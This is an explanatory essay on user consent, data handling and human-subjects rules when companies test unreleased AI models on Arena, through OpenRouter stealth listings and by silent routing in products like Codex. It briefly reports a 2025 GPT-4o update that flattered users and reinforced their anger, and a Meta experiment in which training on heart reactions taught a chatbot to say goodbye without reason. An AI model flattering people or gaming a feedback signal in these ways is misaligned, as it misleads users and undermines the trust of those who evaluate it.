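# Consent and oversight when users unknowingly interact with unreleased AI models

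## Why do companies let the public use AI models before release?

AI companies often let members of the public use a model before they announce it. At the start of November 2026, some programmers who had selected GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found a second entry on their usage pages, "gpt-6.2-astra", for a model that OpenAI had not announced. The Codex menu still showed GPT-6 Astra. In one account, the unannounced model made up about 19.8% of the calls. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026), collected screenshots and noted that OpenAI had confirmed neither the model nor a test. Developers had inferred the test from the usage pages. OpenAI announced the model later that month in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

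If the developers inferred correctly, the programmer took part in an experiment without knowing it. Researchers in medicine and psychology have long debated what experimenters owe their subjects, and tests like this one raise the same question about software that more than a billion people use.

### What counts as unreleased

An unreleased model is a model, or a version of one, that its developer has not announced and made generally available under its own name. The industry has no agreed definition of "release". Arena, a website where visitors compare AI models, uses a narrower definition of "unreleased". Its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, defines a model as unreleased if its weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves) are not open and no public service or API offers it. An API is a connection through which other programs send the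 model requests.

The two definitions lead to different conclusions in real cases. Some developers offer a model to everyone through a public API under a code name, without revealing who made it. Under Arena's wording, that model is arguably released, although nobody outside the company knows what it is. Updates are also hard to classify. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch, all under the same name. A candidate for the next update has the name of a released product, even though the public has never seen it. The broader definition is more useful for questions of consent because it depends on whether users could have known what they were using.

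### Three routes to the public

Companies test models anonymously on comparison sites, where users know that the models' identities are hidden. On Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from "Model A" and "Model B" side by side, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. For an unreleased model, it shows only a code name.

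A stealth model is one that an anonymous provider offers on a marketplace under a code name. The main marketplace for them is OpenRouter, where developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Its *Stealth* page listed a free model called Crouton Alpha on 3 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers*, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe praised an earlier stealth model, Ox Alpha, while some observers guessed that the Chinese lab Z.ai had made it and others guessed Microsoft.

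In silent routing, a company sends a user's request within its own product to a different model from the one displayed, without saying so. The Codex case would be an example if the developers' interpretation is right.

### What companies do with the results

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users or requests to two versions of a product and compares the results. Because assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the model. For chatbots, the company mostly compares preference data, meaning records of which answers people liked better, including votes, thumbs up or down, and return visits.

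Companies use these data partly to choose between candidate versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a ChatGPT update. Staff run the candidate on stored test questions, internal experts talk to it, and safety evaluations follow. OpenAI then gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use. This last step can decide whether the update launches. In April 2025 some expert testers thought an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it, and OpenAI launched it. The company began rolling it back within days because it flattered people and reinforced their anger and doubts.

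Arena turns its votes into a rating. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength *s* and takes the probability that A beats B to be

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If two models are equally strong, each has a one-half probability of winning a vote, and the stronger model's probability approaches one as the gap widens. Because the strengths are estimated from all the votes together, two models can be ranked even if users never compared them directly. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports that the site had gathered more than 240,000 votes by then, and that users' votes agreed well with expert raters' judgments. A developer that enters an unreleased model learns privately where it would rank.

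Developers can also use preference data to train the next model. They first build a reward model, a separate program that predicts how much people will like an answer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe doing both at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. The researchers argued that this was close enough for the scores to help decide which versions to release.

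They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts, and randomly assigned each user of the live product to one. The version with a moderate weight drew 9.7% more hearts than the one with none, and the version with a heavy weight drew 28% more. The heavy version also scored 16% lower on the researchers' measure of helpfulness and began saying goodbye for no reason. People tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so training had rewarded farewells.

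The same experiment shows why companies want so many users. Each version answered at least a million prompts. At one heart per thousand replies, a million replies yield about 1,000 hearts, and the moderate version's gain comes to 97 more. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues assigned whole users to versions but counted every prompt as an independent trial, and one person's reactions tend to resemble each other. A company needs millions of real exchanges to detect modest differences in such a rare signal.

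### Why developers hide the model's identity

Paid testers could not easily supply that volume, and they may be the wrong people anyway. Han and colleagues argue that professional annotators judge answers by guidelines that researchers wrote, while ordinary users have their own goals. LMArena, as Arena called itself in 2025, made a similar case for its volunteers: they bring their own prompts, and they include specialists "you can't hire through labeling firms". This is a good reason to test on the public, but it justifies concealing the test only if people behave differently once they know about it, which they may well do. A programmer who hears that a model is experimental might avoid using it for serious work or try to break it, and the company would then learn less about ordinary use. Han and colleagues did not compare users who knew about the test with users who did not, so their results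 don't show how large this effect is.

Another reason to hide a model's name is that voters who see a famous one may judge the name instead of the answer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* lists blind voting among the features that make Arena's data useful for research. But the name only needs to stay hidden until the vote. Arena reveals the names of released models right afterwards without making the votes less reliable, so preventing bias cannot explain why the maker of an unreleased model should stay hidden for weeks.

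Companies hide their names during these tests for commercial reasons. A company that tests under its own name tells competitors what is coming and roughly how good it is. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider*, a post on the coding-tool maker's website about OpenRouter's stealth releases Quazar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, advises other teams to assume that skilled users will eventually identify the source, and to aim to control the timing of the announcement. It also recommends checking error messages for traces of the provider. Willison (2024), in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, recorded that an error message revealed OpenAI as the source of "gpt2-chatbot", an unexplained model that appeared on Chatbot Arena in May 2024.

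Secrecy also lets a developer hide poor results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models, and showed that testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates that score. If all 27 variants were equally good, their measured ratings would still scatter around the true value, and the highest of 27 independent readings would lie on average about two standard deviations above it. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the statistical effect holds regardless. When a model was first tested anonymously, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough votes come in after release, which should reduce the advantage. Singh and colleagues want strict limits on private testing, but even they accept that developers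 need anonymity before a release.

### Consent and review in older kinds of research

Medical researchers also withhold information from their subjects. In a blinded drug trial, patients do not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but they know they are in a trial and have agreed to take part. Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part after the researchers have explained the purpose, risks and alternatives. Where the rules require it, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on people before it starts.

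Informed consent and review boards took their modern form in response to abuses. In 1947, the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg declared voluntary consent essential. In the United States, the Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. It misled them about their illness and withheld treatment, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that required review boards for much federally funded research and set up a national commission. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named the principles that still underlie American rules: respect for persons, the basis for informed consent; beneficence, the duty to limit harm and weigh it against benefit; and justice in deciding who bears the risks.

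Much like a patient in a blinded trial, an Arena voter knows that a comparison is taking place but not which models are being compared. A user whose request a company silently routes to a different model doesn't know that there is a comparison or which model is answering.

### How likely a user is to meet the model

How many people a company would have to ask for consent depends on how it divides the traffic. Say that it sends a share *p* of all requests to the new model and draws lots separately for each request. One request misses the new model with probability 1 − p. All of a user's *n* requests miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of meeting it at least once is

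1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.198 and n = 10, that comes to about 89%. If the company instead randomly assigns each account to a model once, the chance stays at p however much a person uses the product, but people assigned the new model get it every time.

| Requests a user sends | Lot per request, p = 1% | Lot per request, p = 19.8% | Lot per account, p = 19.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
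| 5 | 4.9% | 66.8% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 89.0% | 19.8% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 98.8% | 19.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 19.8% |

Even a test on 1% of traffic reaches most heavy users if the company draws lots by request.

The company collects the same amount of data whether it randomly assigns the new model by request or by account. Imagine 1,000 people who send ten requests each. At 19.8%, the new model answers about 1,980 of the 10,000 requests. If the company assigns by request, about 890 people get the new model, each a little more than twice on average. If it assigns by account, 198 people get the new model for every request. A faulty answer to a single question is a small risk spread over many users, whereas a model with a bad habit, such as flattery, can do more harm to someone who talks to it every day of the test. Companies that want to know whether people come back have to assign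 by account, because they cannot attribute a return visit to one answer among many from different models. Meta assigned by user in its experiment with the hearts.

The Codex screenshots show both models within one account, which suggests that Codex picks a model at random for each request or task. The 89% is still only an illustration, because the 19.8% comes from a single account and other users posted different shares. If Codex keeps one model for a whole task, *n* counts tasks rather than requests, and the chance of getting the new model rises more slowly.

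## What are users told, and where does their data go?

The programmers in the Codex case learned of GPT-6.2 Astra from a line on a usage page. Visitors to Arena and OpenRouter can learn much more before they type anything, because both sites publish rules for unreleased models. Those rules also cover who may keep what users type, although the documents are not always consistent.

### Arena

Arena's *FAQ* has an entry about the code names in Battle mode, where people vote on two anonymous answers. Arena says there that developers supply it with models before release, "often before they appear anywhere else", and that votes can influence which versions go forward. Anyone who reads the entry knows that some of the answers come from unfinished models. Arena presents this as early access to new technology and does not warn in the entry that an unfinished model might behave worse than a finished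 one.

Arena's evaluation policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, describes how it tests unreleased models. Arena gives each one an anonymous label and adds it to the pool from which it draws the two models it compares. The model stays there until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then reports the results privately to the developer and removes the model. A developer may enter several variants if Arena's system can handle them. The rules are stricter for released models. Once Arena has started testing one, nobody can call off the test, and Arena publishes the score.

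People who vote on a released model can therefore look up how it did, while those who vote on an unreleased one see a code name and may never learn anything else. Psychologists who mislead their subjects, or don't tell them the purpose of a study, are normally expected to debrief them, which means telling them afterwards that they were in an experiment and what it tested. Arena's procedure doesn't include a debriefing. If the developer later releases the model, the score appears under the official name, and neither Arena nor the developer has to tell voters which code name belonged to it.

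Arena limits how often unreleased models can appear. Every battle, the site's term for a single comparison of two answers, must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Unreleased models can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and write up to 40% of the answers, though the actual shares may be far lower. Even if only one battle in ten included an unreleased model, a person who voted in 20 battles would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one.

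A voter cannot tell from the code names how many of the anonymous models belong to the same company. Singh, Nan and colleagues tried to find out for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the study that counted Meta's 27 private variants. They used an automated script to enter battles and ask the anonymous models who had made them. The answers are good evidence but not proof, because models sometimes get this wrong, partly because many are trained on text generated by other companies' models. The same method would now break Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, dated 23 February 2026, which bars users from extracting models' "names, identifiers, or versions" by automated means. Visitors can still ask manually, but Arena doesn't count votes people cast once they know which model is which.

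The more variants a company tests, the more of voters' effort goes to that company. The present policy doesn't allow battles between two unreleased models, so testing 27 variants for the minimum of 1,000 votes each would take at least 27,000 battles.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They argued that this was unfair to smaller developers, who had less data to learn from. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on pre-release testing in March 2024 and that any developer could take part. That is a reasonable answer to other developers. A voter in 2025 could also have known that companies tested unreleased models on the site, but had no way to know that one company was running 27 of them, or that two companies received about two-fifths of the data.

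Arena also lets developers test a model before release with their name attached. A developer can publicly announce that a coming model is on Arena and put it in Direct Chat, where users choose a model and talk to it. Arena then lists a preliminary score, on condition that the developer confirms in writing that it will release the same model and releases it within two weeks of the score.

### What Arena does with the conversations

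Under its evaluation policy, Arena shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models. It first uses tools such as Google Cloud's Sensitive Data Protection to remove personal and sensitive details. In the *FAQ*, Arena assures users that nobody can link them to the data it publishes or shares with developers, because it de-identifies that data.

Arena's *Privacy Policy* is much less reassuring. In it, the company reserves the right to give AI developers a user's content "and other personal information" for evaluating, improving and developing their products, and says it does not necessarily control what they do with it. Under the terms of use, those developers may have no duty to keep the content confidential. The four documents are consistent if the *FAQ* and the evaluation policy describe what Arena does now, and the privacy policy and terms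 of use describe the most it may do. But a user who reads only the *FAQ* will see a firmer promise than the privacy policy supports.

The filter has limits even when Arena applies it faithfully. Such software finds phone and card numbers fairly well because they follow a pattern, but it is much less likely to detect that a long account of a quarrel at a small school identifies the head teacher. A model also has to receive the prompt to answer it, and under the terms users authorise Arena to send their content to the developer's service for that purpose. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it has the prompt within a second. Arena's filter probably applies only to the collections of conversations that it hands over later, since removing names and details from a prompt beforehand would change the question.

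Arena's privacy policy advises users to read each developer's privacy policy to learn how that developer may use their data, and its terms require users to review and obey any extra licence conditions a developer sets. This is tedious but possible when the model has been released. Users who have just voted on a model with a code name can't tell which developer's privacy policy to read.

Besides prompts and votes, Arena's records can also include whether a user highlighted or copied an answer, which is a useful sign of preference from people who never vote. Arena publishes some of the prompts and votes as research datasets, and warns users not to submit anything they would not want the public to see. According to its *FAQ*, it also sells evaluations based on users' feedback to AI labs and other businesses. Under the terms, users grant it a perpetual and irrevocable licence to earn revenue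 from their content.

Visitors accept those terms by browsing the site. By doing so, they declare that they are at least 18 or old enough to make a binding contract, and they promise to leave personal information, including medical and financial details, out of their prompts. Whether this amounts to consent is a separate question, but visitors can easily break the promise without noticing, because people ask chatbots about their own lives, and a question about a rash or a debt includes medical or financial details.

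The simplest way to avoid unreleased models on Arena is not to use Battle mode. In Direct and Side by Side modes, users choose the models by name, though Arena still collects their prompts for research. Neither the *FAQ* nor the evaluation policy mentions a setting that lets users vote in battles without being shown code-named models.

Text is harder to withdraw once users have submitted it. Europeans can object to some uses of their data and ask Arena to delete it, but the company warns that it may be unable to honour requests from people without an account because it cannot verify who they are. Other people may also have copied conversations that Arena has published.

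### OpenRouter's stealth programme

A programmer who uses a stealth model on OpenRouter has to pick it from a list. In each stealth model's listing, OpenRouter explains that an outside company developed and runs the model and wants to stay anonymous during the preview. It also states whether that company keeps the text and whether it trains on it. A careful reader therefore knows before using the model that it is a test and how its data will be handled. Arena does not offer a data statement for each model.

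Anyone who uses such a model also accepts OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, last updated on 14 September 2026. Under the agreement, access is free "in consideration for" the user's content. If the listing mentions training, the anonymous company will log the content in full and keep it. OpenRouter tells people who do not want that not to use the model.

The user grants OpenRouter a perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide licence to the content. OpenRouter may license that content to the anonymous company only if the listing discloses training. The company may use it only to train, evaluate and improve the listed stealth model, and may not license it to others. On paper, this protects users better than Arena's terms, which give Arena a licence for all legal purposes. However, users cannot check whether the company complies and have to rely on OpenRouter, which knows who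 the company is and has a contract with it.

OpenRouter also replaces the user's identity with a hashed identifier, a string computed from the original that is hard to reverse. The anonymous company agrees by contract not to try to identify anyone. If the string stays the same across requests, the company can still tell which requests came from the same account. The prompt text may also identify the user, since programmers' files often contain names, email addresses and passwords. OpenRouter acknowledges in the same contract that the anonymous company will receive any personal data in a prompt.

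For that reason, the agreement forbids users from submitting health information, financial information and other sensitive data, or anything they know, or should know, comes from children under 13. This rule is hard to follow in coding, a common use of these models, because a coding agent opens files by itself and sends their contents to the model. The programmer may not know that a test file contains real customers' details.

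Users guarantee to OpenRouter that they have obtained every permission and consent needed for the content they submit, including for training where the listing mentions it. If a freelance programmer tries a free stealth model on a client's software, for example, she guarantees that the client and anyone whose personal details are in the code have agreed. But she could not have told them which company would get the data, because OpenRouter had not told her.

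The same problem arises when a programmer builds an app on a stealth model. OpenRouter counts the programmer's customers among the people who accept the agreement, but those customers may never have visited OpenRouter or seen the listing. If the programmer tells them nothing, they are in much the same position as someone whose request a company silently routes to an unreleased model.

OpenRouter's agreement also prohibits users from reverse-engineering the model to get its source code and from publishing "confidential technical information" about its performance. It does not explain which facts about a public preview are confidential. Read strictly, the publishing ban could discourage users from reporting faults that others would want to know about.

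### Ox Alpha

The best-documented stealth test is that of Ox Alpha, which OpenRouter listed on 20 August 2026 as a model for coding and long-running tasks. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, also offered it to its own users and, according to The Next Web, promised a week of nearly unlimited free use. OpenCode said the provider could handle 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) a day, or very roughly 75 trillion English words. That figure describes capacity rather than actual use, but the anonymous company was evidently prepared to receive a very large amount of users' work.

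Users could read in OpenRouter's listing, which survives as *Ox Alpha* (2026), that the provider retained prompts and answers but did not train on them. The page does not specify how long the provider would keep the text or what it wanted the text for. Without training on the conversations themselves, a developer's staff can still read them to find where the model failed, group the failures and write new examples to correct them. "Not used for training" probably rules out feeding a user's code into the next model, but it still allows people at an unknown company to read that code.

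While Ox Alpha was anonymous, observers could not settle whether Microsoft or the Chinese lab Z.ai had made it. A programmer whose employer allowed work with Microsoft but not with a Chinese lab could not have known whether they were allowed to use it. *The Next Web* advised European businesses to test it "with nothing that matters", partly because businesses are expected to have a contract with a named company under data protection law.

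The developer's identity was concealed for six days, until Z.ai released the model as GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August (SiliconANGLE, *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash*, 2026). In its post *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, Z.ai confirmed that it had previewed the model as Ox Alpha and said that the model ran entirely on Chinese AI chips. OpenRouter now names Z.ai on the Ox Alpha page.

This is close to a debriefing, and more than Arena's procedure provides. People who return to the page can learn which company has their text, but the disclosure came too late to help anyone decide whether to send that text, and the page offers no way to have it deleted. The disclosure also depended on Z.ai's plans. If the model had disappointed, Z.ai could have withdrawn it and stayed anonymous, as the current agreement still allows.

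That agreement dates from after the Ox Alpha preview, so its protections may not have applied to people who used the model in August. They do apply to Crouton Alpha, which OpenRouter listed in November. Crouton Alpha's anonymous maker may retain text but does not train on it. The agreement specifies precisely what a provider may do when the listing discloses training, but it barely covers what a provider may do with text it only retains.

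The same distinction affects how users can refuse. They can always choose another model, and their account settings let them stop OpenRouter from sending requests to companies that may train on them, with separate switches for free and paid models. That setting would not have blocked Ox Alpha and does not block Crouton Alpha, because their listings rule out training. To keep text away from such providers, users need the stricter "Zero Data Retention" setting, described in OpenRouter's help centre, which limits requests to companies that store nothing. Users can also exclude a particular provider. None of these settings affects requests already sent, and OpenRouter will not delete its own activity logs on request.

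### Silent routing

A company's own product may have no listing or code name for an unreleased model. The first account of the Codex case, 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra疑已灰度内测* (2026), appeared on 2 November and relied on posts by the X user Token Gremlin. He shared one of the screenshots and said that acquaintances in China could also see the model on their pages. Two days later, 凤凰网 cited the technology site TestingCatalog in reporting that such entries had begun to appear on 31 October.

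OpenAI had confirmed nothing by then, and on 6 November EconoTimes' *Codex Usage Records Surface ‘gpt-6.2-astra’ Identifier* (2026) still described the whole line-up of upcoming models as unverified. OpenAI's later announcement proved the name was real, which makes a test more likely, but it is not an admission that Codex had been sending users' requests to the model.

The Chinese reporters argued that the entry could not be a simple display fault because several people had seen it, but a mislabelled record on OpenAI's servers would also show up on many accounts at once. Stronger evidence is that the label matched a model OpenAI was about to announce and that the share differed between users, as it would if Codex chose models at random. Codex might have used the new model for a background step rather than the main answer, but an unreleased model would still have been working on people's code.

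Users have often suspected such tests on much weaker evidence. In June 2026, some subscribers who had selected GPT-5.5 Pro in ChatGPT thought a different model was answering and guessed that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news site, they said that web designs and 3D games came out better than before, and that tasks that used to take about 10 minutes took 20 to 40 minutes or more than an hour. A new model would explain this, but so would busy servers or a decision to let the old model reason for longer. Impressions of quality are also unreliable once people have heard a rumour. Without a record like the Codex usage page, outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell which explanation is right.

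OpenAI did acknowledge switching models in an earlier dispute, in September 2025, when ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o complained that another model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, explained on X that the company was testing a safety system. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional subjects, the system could switch single messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 meant to handle them with more care. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. OpenAI had announced the plan in a blog post at the start of that month, but subscribers objected that they had chosen GPT-4o and were not told at the moment of the switch.

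The switch was meant to protect people in distress, and the content of a message triggered it, so the case differs from an A/B test that picks users at random. It also mostly involved released models, since GPT-5 had come out in August. However, some users reported finding the label "gpt-5-chat-safety" in the data that ChatGPT exchanged with OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI had not offered a model under that name. If those users read the label correctly, some of the most sensitive conversations on the service went to a version that OpenAI had never told the public about.

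A complaint in March 2026 concerned tests in the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In plan mode, the agent drafts a plan before it changes any code. A company can run such a test without a new model by changing the written instructions it sends to the model along with the user's request. Users may notice this as much as they would a new model, because the tool behaves differently from one day to the next for no visible reason. But the company has already evaluated and released the model, so the complaint belongs to the older argument about A/B tests in software. Of these disputes, only the Codex case has good evidence of an entirely new model.

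### What customers agree to in a company's own product

The contracts for such products describe changes in general terms. In the 2025 version of its services agreement for business customers, OpenAI reserves the right to "update the Services periodically". It promises to email customers if an update materially reduces what the services can do. The customer then has five business days to give thirty days' notice that it is ending the contract. This right does not apply when the update affects a feature that OpenAI offers as a beta or for evaluation.

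The clause does not mention experiments, and it fits them badly. OpenAI would presumably regard a candidate for its next flagship as an improvement, so it would have no reduction to announce. A trial on a fifth of the requests might not count as an update, since it could end within days. If the new model turned out worse, customers who didn't know they had been using it could hardly complain of reduced functionality. The customer's remedy is to leave, but a worried customer would probably want to stay with the model he or she chose.

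Silent routing changes less about how users' text is handled than the other two routes do, because the same company receives it under the same privacy policy. But those policies are permissive. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the policies of six American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using questions drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The material could include health and biometric information and uploaded files, and for four developers it appeared to include children's chats.

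These findings concern what the companies wrote, and the researchers noted that the policies often left out essential information, so actual practice may be better or worse. The findings still make it likely that a company can use a conversation with an unreleased model to compare that model against the old one, and may later train on the same text. Users can often opt out of the training. ChatGPT, for example, has a setting that stops OpenAI from training on a person's chats. But the setting does not determine which model answers, so someone who uses it to opt out may reasonably believe they are no longer helping to develop new models and still be part of a test.

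Arena's visitors and OpenRouter's stealth users get free use of models in return for their data, and OpenRouter states this exchange outright. Many Codex users, however, pay for the service. If OpenAI did route their requests to GPT-6.2 Astra, they would have been paying for a named product while helping to test another. Some may have been glad of the better model, but they would have had no chance to agree to the test beforehand.

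The table shows what an attentive user can know on each route. The last column describes a test the company has not disclosed, and much of that column would change if the company put a notice in the product.

| | Battle mode on Arena | Stealth model on OpenRouter | Silent routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a test running? | Yes, and a code name after the vote points to an unreleased model | Yes, the listing describes an anonymous preview | Unknown, unless a usage page or odd behaviour gives it away |
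| Which model is it? | Code name only | Code name only, until the maker reveals more | Unknown, and the menu names a different model |
| Which company made it? | Usually unknown | Unknown until the maker comes forward, if it ever does | Presumably the company that owns the product |
| What happens to the text? | Arena shares conversations with the developer after filtering and publishes some; its privacy policy allows it to share more | It goes to the anonymous company; the listing states whether that company keeps it or trains on it | The company treats it like any other chat, which often means training by default |
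| How can the user refuse? | Choose named models in Direct or Side by Side mode | Choose another model, exclude the provider or require zero data retention | Stop using the product; switching off training does not stop the test |

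## Does this count as human subjects research?

In the United States, researchers' duty to ask people before studying them comes mainly from the Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects human research subjects. Federal agencies published it in 1991 and substantially revised it in 2017. By then, health researchers had begun to rely more on stored data and less on direct contact with people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

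The Common Rule requires consent only if the activity is research, involves a human subject, is not exempt, and is linked to the federal government or to an institution that has promised to follow the rule. Even then, an IRB can waive consent. The definitions below come from *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a copy that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides for researchers. The government's online code still listed the same sections in June 2026 (eCFR, *Basic HHS Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects*, 2026).

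Three imaginary cases show how the tests work:

- **The university site.** Researchers with a federal grant invite the public to compare anonymous AI models, some of them unreleased. They publish papers and datasets.
- **The company site.** A company without federal money runs the same website and also publishes papers and datasets.
- **The internal test.** A chatbot company randomly assigns some accounts to an unreleased model for a month without telling anyone. It compares how often people return and how they rate the answers, and publishes nothing.

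A university site can become a company site. Chatbot Arena, for example, began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its founders turned it into a company in 2025.

### Is it research?

HHS defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (section 46.102). It excludes four kinds of activity: journalism and scholarship about particular people, public health surveillance, criminal investigations, and national security operations. Product testing isn't among them, so whether a test counts as research depends on what the company designed it to find out.

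The university site clearly qualifies. So does the company site, because the definition has no exception for businesses. Arena has published its methods in academic papers, open-sourced its ranking code and released part of its data so that others can audit the results. It would be hard to argue that this work serves only the company's own decisions.

An internal test usually does not meet the definition of research. If a company only wants to know whether one model should replace another in its own product, the answer has little use elsewhere. But an identical test would be research if the company ran it to learn something general, such as whether flattery makes people return to a chatbot. This is true even if the company keeps the result secret, because the definition concerns the study's purpose and does not mention publication.

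Many tests serve both product development and general knowledge. Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta, in which users' heart reactions rewarded a chatbot for saying goodbye, helped the company develop its product and also gave other developers a general lesson about training on feedback. Publication is good evidence that a study was meant to produce general knowledge. If a study is unpublished, outsiders can rarely tell what the company wanted to learn.

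### Is the user a human subject?

Under the HHS definition (also section 46.102), a living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them through "intervention or interaction with the individual" and then uses, studies or analyses it. The person also counts if the researcher works with their identifiable private information, even if the researcher never interacts with them.

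Interventions include "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. Replacing the model that answers a programmer's requests plausibly counts as an intervention, because it changes a tool the programmer works with. Interaction includes communication between researcher and subject, so asking a website visitor for a vote plausibly counts as an interaction.

Under the regulation, private information includes information that people provide for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view. A person who describes a rash to an ordinary chatbot probably has that expectation. A visitor to Arena has less reason for it, since the site publishes some conversations and warns people that it does. Arena may therefore hold less private information, in this sense, than a company that keeps conversations on its own servers.

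The information must also be identifiable, meaning that the researcher can readily find out whose it is. Removing names and account details may take a dataset outside this part of the definition. But the Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators doubt whether the current test protects privacy well enough, because AI and other new technologies make it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Removing names also makes no difference if the researcher obtained the information by interacting with people or intervening in what they do, because that part of the definition does not require the information to be identifiable.

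### Is a vote about the person or the model?

Both parts of the definition require the information to be about the person. An Arena vote is hard to classify because it comes from a visitor but expresses an opinion about a model.

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) examines the same problem for crowdworkers, people whom researchers hire online for small tasks such as labelling text. It concludes that crowdworkers are human subjects in some studies and more like temporary members of the research team in others.

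Their clear cases of human subjects research include an experiment on how to collect better questions for testing AI. One group of workers read passages and wrote questions about them. Another group tried to write questions that would fool a model, and earned an extra 15 cents for each success. The researchers were studying the workers, because they compared the two groups' questions to learn how the set-up affected the workers' behaviour.

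Kaushik and colleagues argue that workers who merely label parts of speech to train a model aren't human subjects. Researchers sometimes label the text themselves, and the same task should have the same classification whoever does it. Researchers who label text are plainly not experimenting on themselves, so workers who do the same aren't subjects either. The labels come from a person but are about the text, and they help build a tool for later research. If providing information were enough to make someone a human subject, every member of every research team would be one, because colleagues constantly give each other information that they use in their studies.

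The same argument could apply to a vote. Few people would call it an experiment on an employee if the employee read two anonymous answers and picked the better one. Guidance from university review boards supports both sides of the argument. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College under which interviews about things, such as a cafeteria's menus, may not be human subjects research. A vote for Model A is much like an opinion about a menu. Under Loyola University's guidance, the criteria are whether researchers will present or publish the data and whether they interact with participants or use identifiable private information about them. The criteria do not include whom the information is about, so a published study of votes would probably count.

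But symmetry works less well for preferences than for labels. Two competent people should usually agree that "quickly" is an adverb, so it hardly matters who labels it. They may reasonably disagree about which of two explanations is better, and the company wants to know about that disagreement. Han and colleagues preferred ordinary users to professional annotators for much the same reason. If a staff member's vote can't replace a user's, they aren't doing quite the same task.

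A study can also be about a model and still count as human subjects research. A drug trial is about a drug, but the patients' blood pressure is information about the patients. Kaushik and colleagues use blood pressure to make the related point that researchers can collect information about particular people without wanting to learn about them as individuals. An Arena rating estimates how likely people are to prefer one model's answers to another's, which is a fact about people as well as about models. A defender of the site could answer that blood pressure is a property of the patient's body, whereas a vote is a judgment about a text. That distinction is fair for a vote on whether some code works, but weaker for a vote on which answer was more comforting.

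The distinction does little to exclude the internal test, because the company is measuring what people do. It recorded return visits, hours of use and hearts, and randomly assigned people to models to see how each would change that behaviour. This closely resembles the experiment with the 15-cent bonus. People in the internal test therefore fit the definition of a human subject better than voters on a comparison site do, although they know least about the test.

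Kaushik and colleagues think that if crowdworkers are part of the research team, employment law and workplace rules should protect them. But Arena does not pay or employ its voters, and users in a silent test don't know that they are doing any work. Whether or not the argument from symmetry is right, neither group has the protections it relies on.

The status of data can also change after researchers collect it. In one case that Kaushik and colleagues discuss, teams had released text written by crowdworkers, with a coded label for each worker instead of a name. Other researchers later used it to train models that predicted which worker had written a document. The first teams had not studied the workers, and the later researchers had not interacted with them, so neither group may have needed a board's review. If one team had done both parts, it would have needed a review. Kaushik and colleagues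 call this a loophole and propose that releasing data should count the same as studying it, and that boards should consider connected studies together.

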